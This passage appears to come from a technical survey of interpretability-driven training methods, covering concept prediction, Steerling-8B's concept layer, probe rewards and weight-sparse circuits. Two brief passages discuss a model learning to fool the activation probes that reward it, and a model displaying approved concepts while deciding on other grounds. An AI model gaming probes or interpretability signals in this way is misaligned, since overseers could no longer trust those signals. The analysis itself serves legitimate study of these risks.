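Extra computation can help a lot even without concepts. In *PonderLM*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) run the whole network repeatedly for each token, each time feeding back an average of the token embeddings weighted by the model's current prediction. They report that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained this way outperformed the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter one. An ordinary model with the same number of parameters is therefore a lenient baseline for CoCoMix, and one with the same compute would be stricter.

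The choice of labels also matters. The new model needed 17.5% fewer tokens to reach the same performance when latents were selected by attribution rather than by how active they were. It did worse when trained to predict GPT-2's whole activation vector than when trained on SAE labels. Tack and colleagues suggest that the SAE filters out noise, but the comparison also changed the task from classification to regression, which may explain the result.

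None of these tests shows that the labels have to be meaningful concepts. Latents from a dictionary of random directions, ranked by attribution in the same way, would also carry information about the next token, as would k-means clusters of GPT-2's activations. Training with these as control labels would show whether meaningful concepts are needed, and whether it matters that SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different latents. If random directions worked as well as SAE latents, the benefit would come from a sparse summary of a trained model's activations, and the quality of the dictionary would hardly matter.

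### Learning the concepts during pretraining

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of CoCoMix. Its closest successors learn their concepts during training, without an SAE or the older model. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, which averages the activation vectors of every four consecutive tokens and is trained to predict the average of the next four.

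The prediction has to be a mixture of learned code vectors. ConceptLM cuts each average into segments, and each segment has its own list of 64 codes. A small transformer predicts how much weight each code should get for the next group of tokens, and the model adds the weighted sum to the token vectors that follow. The loss has three terms. One moves the nearest code towards each segment, much as k-means moves its centroids. The other two are the squared error of the prediction and the usual next-token loss.

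These codes are concepts only in a loose sense. The 12 segments allow 64¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹, far more than any training text could use, and nobody has named them. CoCoMix feeds particular features recovered from GPT-2 back into training, whereas ConceptLM uses the general property of predicting at a coarser scale through a limited set of codes.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on 8 billion tokens. They compared ConceptLM with the ordinary design, with a version of that design that had two extra layers to match ConceptLM's size, and with ContextLM, an earlier model that also processes groups of tokens but has no explicit loss for predicting concepts. The table gives average perplexities on four sets of text.

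| Size of ordinary model | Ordinary | Extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 101.94 | 99.14 | 87.19 | 84.75 |
| 355 million | 52.57 | 52.55 | 43.06 | 40.51 |
| 774 million | 36.35 | 32.89 | 31.80 | 29.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.68 | 30.01 | 25.93 | 26.38 |

ContextLM achieves most of the improvement at three of the four sizes, and at the largest it does slightly better than ConceptLM. Processing text in groups therefore seems to matter more than the concept loss. Liu and colleagues also added the concept module to Llama 3.1 8B and continued its training on 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on four benchmarks than a version with the same number of parameters, but only 0.1 points higher than Llama with plain continued training.

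The largest test so far is in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), by the Intern-NCP Team at Shanghai AI Lab. They inserted an eight-layer concept module into the middle of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and trained the resulting 8.9-billion-parameter network from scratch on 5.73 trillion tokens. It reached OLMo's final pretraining loss after 51.3% of the tokens. It scored 2.45 points higher than OLMo on average across downstream tests, and 5.99 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

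However, the new model is larger than OLMo and has extra connections between its layers. It came close to the training loss of an ordinary network with 8.9 billion parameters while using 85% of the compute. This saving is useful but much smaller than the comparison with OLMo suggests. Based on controlled experiments, the team attributes gains to both the architecture and the concept loss.

Training on concepts can also make a model worse at predicting text overall. *Conceptizer* (2026) adds concept targets after pretraining. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the typical probability of the correct word at the targeted positions was 0.27% with this method, compared with 0.10% after further training on next tokens. But perplexity over all tokens was worse, at 19.31 compared with 17.85.

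### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

A discovered concept can also mark something a model should not learn to use. In concept ablation fine-tuning, an analyst finds directions in a model's activations with PCA or an SAE, picks out those that represent an unwanted concept, and removes them from the activations while the model is fine-tuning on new data. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted subspace, each activation vector h becomes

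h′ = h − VVᵀh.

For a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the inner product is 3. Subtracting 3v from h leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to v. The gradient passes through the same projection during backpropagation, so the layers below get no signal at that point to strengthen or weaken the concept along v, and fine-tuning has to reduce the loss in other ways.

Rao and colleagues removed background concepts such as "forest" and "beach" from their bird classifier only after training it. Removing those directions during fine-tuning would discourage the model from relying on the background, and it would not require new photographs of birds in unusual settings, such as gulls in forests.

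SAE directions usually overlap, so the analyst has to remove the subspace they span in one step. Suppose the unwanted directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and h is (0, 5, 1). Removing the first direction changes nothing, because h has no component along it. Removing the second then leaves (−2.4, 1.8, 1), which does have a component along the first. Removing the whole subspace in one step leaves (0, 0, 1).

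The projection also weakens wanted concepts whose directions overlap with v. A concept whose direction has an inner product of 0.8 with v keeps only 0.6 of its length. An unwanted concept can survive if the model also represents it elsewhere. In the bird classifier, removing the "beach" direction would leave in place any response the "gull" latent has to water. If the ablation stops after fine-tuning, the later layers receive the removed directions again and will respond to them as the original model did, except where fine-tuning has changed their weights.

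### Features as rewards

Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring takes little compute when a program can check the answer, but checking facts in a long text requires searches and a capable judge. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes that read a model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes, so the study tests activations as a training signal but doesn't test unsupervised discovery.

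The experiments used Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model reviews it in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction succeeds. The reward is their estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

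The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. It samples 32 responses to each flagged claim and uses the reward probes to choose among them.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer make the rest more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

Only the first part remains if someone runs the trained model without the probes. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The probes missed 44% of the false claims, and the system didn't resolve 42% of the ones they caught.

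Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When they sampled 256 responses per false claim, choosing by probe also gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's written ratings. The activations evidently contained information about accuracy that those ratings didn't reflect.

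The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't improve by making fewer claims. Inserted corrections lowered the number to 59.1. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so its errors could affect both, although the researchers also checked its labels by hand.

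A model rewarded by a probe may learn to fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues therefore computed the rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the text written by the model being trained. That model could influence its reward only through what it wrote. After training, in a test with one seed, they used the same probes on the trained model's own activations to choose among its responses, and the success rates were almost the same.

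## A language model with a layer of labelled and discovered concepts

CoCoMix gives a language model concept vectors, but the model's later layers don't have to use them. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its labelled and discovered concepts are at the end of the network, just before the model turns an activation vector into scores for tokens. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the design and training. The figures for the model come from the company, and many rely on language models as judges.

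### Three parts of one vector

As in other language models, the score of a token y is the inner product of its vector W_y with the last activation vector h. Steerling-8B first writes h as a sum:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The labelled part k̂ is a weighted sum of 33,732 concept vectors, one for each labelled concept. A small network takes h as input and gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1. The discovered part û has the same form, with 101,196 concept vectors that have no labels. The residual ε is what these two parts leave over. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at a time.

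The score then splits exactly into three terms, because the inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products:

h · W_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

The first two terms split again into one contribution per concept. In an example from Guide Labs, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to a passage of the reply included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but also "Small Number Representations".

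The residual is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, so the three parts add up to exactly h whatever k̂ and û are. For example, if h = (3, 4) and W_y = (1, 2), the score is 11. The last column below shows the concepts' share of the sum of the three terms' absolute values.

| Labelled part | Discovered part | Residual | Terms of the score | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 4 + 4 + 3 | 73% |
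| (−5, 7) | (1, 1) | (7, −4) | 9 + 3 − 1 | 92% |

The vectors in the second row are arbitrary, but the split is just as exact and the concepts' share is higher. An SAE on an ordinary model's last activation vector would also split the scores exactly if we counted its reconstruction error as a third term.

The concept layer is therefore not a strict bottleneck. Removing it from the finished model would not change any prediction unless someone had edited a concept. The concepts matter only to the extent that training has made them account for most of h.

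Guide Labs measures this with the share in the last column, averaged over many predictions. The concepts' share is 87.6% and the residual's is 12.4%. The concepts' share combines the labelled and discovered parts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from labelled concepts. Terms that cancel can also inflate it. If the labelled part added 100 to a score, the discovered part subtracted 100 and the residual added 11, the concepts' share would be 95%, even though the two concept parts cancel and the whole score of 11 comes from the residual.

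### Four losses

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It works through the text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several tokens of a block at once. Its main training objective is the sum of four losses:

loss = text + labels + reconstruction + independence.

The text loss is low when the model gives the hidden tokens a high probability. While training the model on this loss, Guide Labs removed a random 10% of the residual, and 30% in a shorter final stage, to discourage the model from relying on the residual.

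The label loss compares the concept weights with labels. These apply to chunks, passages of roughly 150 tokens of ordinary text or 256 of mathematics or code, and don't say which token expresses a concept. The model therefore has to combine its token-level weights into one probability for the chunk:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − kₜ),

where kₜ is the concept's weight at token t. For three tokens with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.45, if the chunk has the label, and −log 0.36, or about 1.02, if it doesn't.

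A single high weight anywhere in the chunk, even on a comma, satisfies this rule. Many tiny weights can also satisfy it. In a chunk of 150 tokens, a weight of 0.01 on every token gives 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.78. The loss also treats a missing label as meaning the concept is absent, so it penalises the model for detecting a concept that the labelling process missed.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to represent what the labelled concepts leave out. The target for the discovered part is h minus the labelled part computed from the true labels. In the first row of the table, if (2, 1) is the correct labelled part, the target is (1, 3). The discovered part is (0, 2), so the squared error is 2.

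The independence loss penalises covariance between entries of the labelled part and entries of the discovered part. This discourages the cancellation in the example above, where one part adds what the other subtracts. But covariance detects only linear relationships. For example, if an entry of the labelled part is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and an entry of the discovered part is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first value determines the second.

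The reconstruction and independence losses train only the discovered part and don't directly affect the layers below. The discovered part is therefore much like an SAE trained alongside the network on whatever the labels don't cover.

The text loss can also cause leakage in the concept weights. To limit this leakage, Guide Labs replaced the predicted labelled part with the one computed from the labels. It did this every time at first, then half the time, and had stopped by the end of the final stage.

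Continuing the replacement helped concept vectors match their names in a test on 1.5-billion-parameter models. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that each vector promotes match the concept's name. The average rose to about 3.7 when the replacement continued half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it stopped early in training. The models predicted text equally well in both cases, so prediction quality doesn't show whether the units still match their names.

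### Where the labels come from

Language models produced the labels with a process that Guide Labs calls Atlas. Mistral Small 3.1 first wrote tags, such as "fishing techniques", for 44 million chunks of text. Removing duplicates left about 14 million tags, which the researchers converted into vectors and grouped into 80,000 clusters with k-means. Mistral rejected about 17,000 incoherent clusters, named the rest and helped merge near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, and the researchers added about 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign the labels and applied them to 11 billion chunks.

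Atlas clusters descriptions of text rather than activations, so its list of concepts existed before anyone looked inside the network, as with the label-free concept bottleneck. Only Steerling-8B's discovered concepts count as found without supervision in the network's own activations.

The labels that Steerling-8B trained on are noisy. They came from the smaller model and averaged 2.94 when Mistral rated their relevance to their chunks, on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". Mistral's own tags averaged 3.62. People who rated tags and concepts on 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

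A separate study tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each one, the researchers listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = frequency in chunks with the label / frequency in all chunks.

Nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts and tried to name what each concept's words had in common. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from.

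| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Other people in the study | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject catalogue | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of words as well as people can. But 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library, and the study tested the names against the text, not against Steerling-8B's units.

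The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the units detect the labelled concepts in new text with an area under the curve (AUC) of 96.2%. A chunk with a concept therefore gets a higher score than a chunk without it 96.2% of the time. The units can still pick out many wrong chunks because most concepts are rare. In one test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk, so an average concept occurs in about one chunk in 4,000. At this AUC, about 150 of the other 3,999 chunks would on average score higher than the one with the concept.

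### What the network discovered

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names a discovered concept by taking the inner product of its vector with each token's vector in W_y. The tokens with the highest values show what the concept makes the model more likely to write. One concept promotes British spellings, and another words for "you" in six languages. Others cover numbers written as words, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. Many of these concern the form of the text, which the mostly topical labels tend to leave out.

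The company compared the discovered concepts with the labelled ones in two ways. A formula based on the model's vectors gave most labelled concepts a coherence of 0.35 to 0.45, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most discovered ones. A language model also rated each concept from 0 to 10 based on its top tokens and name. Both groups mostly scored 7 to 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness.

These ratings would be more informative with a suitable control. Guide Labs shows that randomly chosen neuron directions in three other models promote tokens with no clear pattern, but single neurons are a weak baseline, and SAE latents from an ordinary model would be a stronger one. Rating random combinations of Steerling-8B's own discovered vectors in the same way would show whether the particular directions matter.

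To save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 discovered vectors from 256 shared directions, so the discovered part can vary in only 256 of the activation vector's 4,096 dimensions. With so many vectors in so few dimensions, the uniqueness condition from dictionary learning can guarantee a unique description only when at most eight concepts are active. Steerling-8B uses up to 128, so many different combinations of concepts may produce the same discovered part.

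The shared directions could also explain why the discovered concepts lie apart from the labelled ones on the company's two-dimensional map. Vectors that all lie in one small subspace might form a separate region even if their meanings overlapped with those of the labelled concepts. Guide Labs, however, takes the separation as confirmation that the two groups differ in structure.

Guide Labs argues that a fixed library solves the problem of SAEs learning different features with different seeds, because every training run has to use the same concepts. This applies only to the labelled concepts. The discovered concepts are not fixed, so they could change with the seed, as an SAE's features do.

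### Changing the discovered part and the residual

Guide Labs tested the design on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Increasing the number of discovered concepts from three times to five times the number of labelled ones didn't measurably improve text prediction or interpretability. The comparison didn't include a model without discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much they add.

Giving every discovered concept an independent vector, instead of building all the vectors from 256 shared directions, raised the concepts' share of the scores from about 80% to 90%. The model predicted text about equally well either way. The company kept the shared directions because independent vectors would use about 15 times as much memory in the full model.

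Removing the residual during training did much more harm. The model was worse at predicting text throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage from four options, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. The concepts' share was 100% only because nothing else could contribute.

According to Guide Labs, however, removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the other result because the residual may matter more during training, when the text loss can train the lower layers directly through it. The test on the finished model is better evidence that the predictions depend on concepts, since the model has to produce its answers from the concepts alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labelled concepts from that of the discovered ones.

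### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Guide Labs trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models of up to 5 billion parameters, with and without the layer. In the fitted curves for the diffusion models, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. The gap in loss therefore shrinks as compute increases, and it also shrinks for the next-token models.

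The company doesn't conclude that concepts help larger models learn. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it took up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. This handicap shrinks as models grow, and that could hide some other harm to learning that increases with model size.

The comparison also covers a narrower range than the company's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The compute budgets of the models with and without the concept layer overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, and it has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same data. The runs make a large penalty at small scale unlikely, but the claim of a small, fixed penalty at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

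Guide Labs extrapolated from the same small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model gives a hidden token a probability about 10% lower than predicted. Guide Labs also extrapolated four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in the small models.

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | one of the four losses |
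| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 | one of the four losses |
| Concepts' share of the scores | 91.9% | 87.6% | reconstruction loss pushes it up |
| Match between vectors and names, 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 | no direct loss in the small models |

Larger models usually reach lower training losses, so the first two improvements are unsurprising. The match between vectors and names is more persuasive because nothing in the small models' training rewarded it directly, although a language model again judged the match.

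Tests on small models also missed some problems. Tests at 1.5 billion parameters had favoured hiding more and more of the text as training went on, but in the full run this lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by about a quarter from its peak. The independence loss stayed near zero for two thirds of the run and then rose to about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to hiding so much of the text and to replacing predicted concepts with labels less often. The final stage restored the MMLU score but lowered the independence loss only from 1.91 to 1.55.

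The next table compares Steerling-8B with other open models on seven benchmarks. The last column leaves out the mathematics test GSM8K.

| Model | Training compute | Average | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
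| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable training budgets. It outperforms LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after a final training stage with extra mathematical text. It is ten points behind LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about twice as much compute. The table measures what Steerling-8B can do, but the models differ in data and training methods, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from Steerling-8B's concepts.

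### Does a concept cause what the model writes?

The exact split covers only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers before it, which compute h, are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. In the savings example, the split shows how much "Risk and Danger" added to the scores of the words in the reply, but not how the model detected a risky plan or arrived at its advice.

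Guide Labs accepts this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. It promises answers to specific questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a word. It also traces outputs back to words in the prompt by measuring how a score changes as a prompt token moves from a mask symbol to its actual value. Masks appeared throughout the model's training, so a mask is a better stand-in for a missing word than the arbitrary values other methods use. These methods cover the input and output ends of the computation, but not the steps between them.

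A unit can therefore match its label perfectly without causing what the model writes. If the lower layers have already determined that the model will give a warning, h will contain information about risk, and the "Risk and Danger" unit will respond to it. Lowering the unit's weight while holding the rest of the sum fixed changes the word scores by exactly the predicted amount, but the model might still give the same advice in other words.

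The split doesn't reveal leakage either. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. A reader would wrongly attribute all of that unit's effect to sports.

Steering tests whether concepts affect more than the final scores. For each of 72 random concepts, Guide Labs added the concept's vector to the activations of several layers while the model wrote. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

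| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before the final stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before the final stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the final stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly changes what the model writes, but it lowers quality. Even after the final stage, it only matched the earlier result for prompting. Before that stage, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. A unit detects its concept with one set of weights and adds it to the sum with a separate vector, like the encoder row and decoder column of an SAE, so adding the vector to the lower layers doesn't necessarily activate the unit.

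### Training a network to look interpretable

Guide Labs addressed the steering problem by training the model to respond to steering. In four short phases of the final training stage, it added concept vectors to the activations and used two new losses. One rewarded the model for activating the matching unit, and the other for giving more probability to the concept's high-lift words. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the combined steering score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

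The model is now easier to control, but the steering test is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. A unit may respond to its vector because the model uses the concept in that form, or because training with the new losses reinforced that response.

The same objection applies to training on any signal of interpretability. A network can lower the label loss by reorganising its computation around the labelled concepts, or by adding units that predict those concepts correctly while it computes its answer from other information. The loss is equally low in both cases. Prasad and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used probes as rewards, and they ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model. Steerling-8B has no such separation, because the label loss trains the same network it measures.

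Guide Labs replies that explanations added after training are no more certain to be valid, since nothing in an ordinary model's training makes them so. Its design also makes it harder for the network to bypass the concepts. Removing part of the residual during training penalises predictions that depend on it, and replacing predicted concepts with true labels makes hidden information in the concept weights less useful. These measures discourage the network from bypassing the concepts, but they can't show whether it still does.

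Tests that training didn't reward would be more informative. One could subtract a labelled concept's contribution from h and train a new probe to detect the concept in what remains. If the probe still detected it easily, the model would have another copy of the concept that edits to the unit don't change. The discovered concepts already provide a test of this kind. No loss required them to be readable, yet many of them promote a recognisable group of words.

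The question will matter more if developers reward models for the concepts they use to reach a decision, as the company suggests for future work. A model could receive that reward by activating the approved concepts in its last layer after its lower layers had already determined the decision on other grounds.

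## Sparsity imposed on activations, weights and attention

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to match a fixed list of labels. Other designers build in only a general property, sparsity, and let the network learn its own concepts during training. They let only a few neurons be strongly active at once, give each neuron only a few connections, or let each token attend to only a few others.

### Making neurons compete

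In an ordinary MLP sublayer, each neuron applies a function such as ReLU, or its smooth relative GELU, to its own input. Its output doesn't depend on what the other neurons receive, so a network can spread a feature over many neurons at no cost. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function that makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Here x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The softmax turns the inputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. A feature on a single neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over several neurons loses most of it. The table shows two features of equal length in a layer of eight neurons.

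| Input | Length of input | Length after SoLU | Length after layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron at 4, the rest at 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| four neurons at 2, the rest at 0 | 4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

With SoLU alone, the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then followed SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and rescales the result to a standard length. With this change, the models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size, at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

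To measure readability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron on the passages that activated it most, and counted it as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. One readable neuron, for example, fired on numbers only when they counted people. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the neurons were readable with SoLU and 35% without. At 64 layers the figures were 42% and 33%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 60 neurons per model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU may account for only part of the gain.

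The last column of the table shows the weakness of the design. Layer normalisation restores the spread-out feature to the same length as the concentrated one, so the network can still use features that SoLU has made almost invisible. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result is consistent with the calculation in the table.

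The readability test could not detect such hidden features, because it used only the strongest activations, measured before normalisation. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the test, especially for designs that push strong activations towards a single meaning. They also treat the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could spread features out again. However, normalisation can also make a network easier to train, which is why they had added it.

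### Replacing activations with codes

*Codebook Features* (2023) puts a stricter limit on activations by giving each hidden layer a codebook of learned vectors, called codes. The network replaces the layer's activation vector with a combination of the k codes that best match it.

With k = 1, this resembles k-means, with the codes as centroids. Unlike in k-means, the later layers have to work with the code, so the clusters are part of the network's computation. A larger k allows combinations, so a codebook of 1,000 codes can produce 499,500 different vectors with k = 2, compared with 1,000 with k = 1. In a grouped version, several codebooks each supply one segment of the vector, much as in ConceptLM.

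An analyst can write down the state of such a layer as a short list of code numbers and change it by swapping one code for another. The codes replace the activation vector entirely, whereas Steerling-8B's concept layer also passes on a residual. But the constraint doesn't prevent one code from representing several unrelated concepts, so someone still has to check what each code stands for.

### Training with most weights at zero

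SoLU and codebooks limit activations but leave the weights dense, so a readable neuron may still be connected to thousands of others. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post by Leo Gao of OpenAI, explains that limiting the weights directly guarantees that the units interact sparsely, with no interference weights (unwanted connections between features that overlap).

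Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small GPT-2-style models with sparse weights on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of four weights, (0.9, −0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.9, −0.7, 0, 0). A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the weights that were kept.

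The model starts dense, and the number of non-zero weights allowed usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. The procedure is also designed to leave each neuron at least four non-zero weights, so that fewer neurons go dead. Activations are also mildly limited, usually to one non-zero entry in four, so the models' readability may not come from weight sparsity alone. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped but too much made the trade-off worse.

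### The smallest circuit for a task

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow the variable's name.

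For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs it. They gave every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, an on/off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. They then trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes, until they had the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

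The size of a circuit is the number of non-zero weights between its nodes. When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Part of this difference follows from the constraint on the weights, because the pruning removes nodes but not individual weights. Ten neurons that read from ten channels therefore have 100 connections in a dense model and perhaps two or three in a sparse one.

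The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9.

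A circuit for nested lists determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket over 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the complete model did. This confirmed prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its size is. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

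### Whether the circuits are faithful

Gao and colleagues found that a circuit still performed its task when they fixed every other node at its average value, but performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit's own nodes. In this sense, the circuits are sufficient and necessary for their tasks.

A pruned circuit can pass the sufficiency test but work differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained his own sparse models on simple stories and repeated the pruning on three language tasks. He counted nodes instead of connections and also found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of the tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

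He then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which it had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she". The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have assembled that circuit from parts the model uses for other tasks.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit that uses the second name to choose the opposite pronoun is always right on those sentences, but always wrong when both people have the same sex. The full model was right on 81% of the same-sex sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that failed on nearly all of them. The runs differed only in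 their random starting values and data order.

Layer normalisation also contributes to this problem. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation scales them up again, so a few nodes that weakly favour the right answer can appear to be enough. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault and that his results are little evidence for or against sparse training itself. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and he suspects that averages give more faithful circuits. But with averages, even the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, which requires that giving irrelevant nodes any value they normally take doesn't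 change the result.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text the model was trained on, rather than on a chosen task.

They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote 100 short Python functions, each intended to pick out the tokens where the weight matters. To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function fired, and then did the reverse:

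recovery = 1 − (loss increase with the weight kept only where the function fires) / (loss increase without the weight),

inverse = 1 − (loss increase with the weight kept only elsewhere) / (loss increase without the weight).

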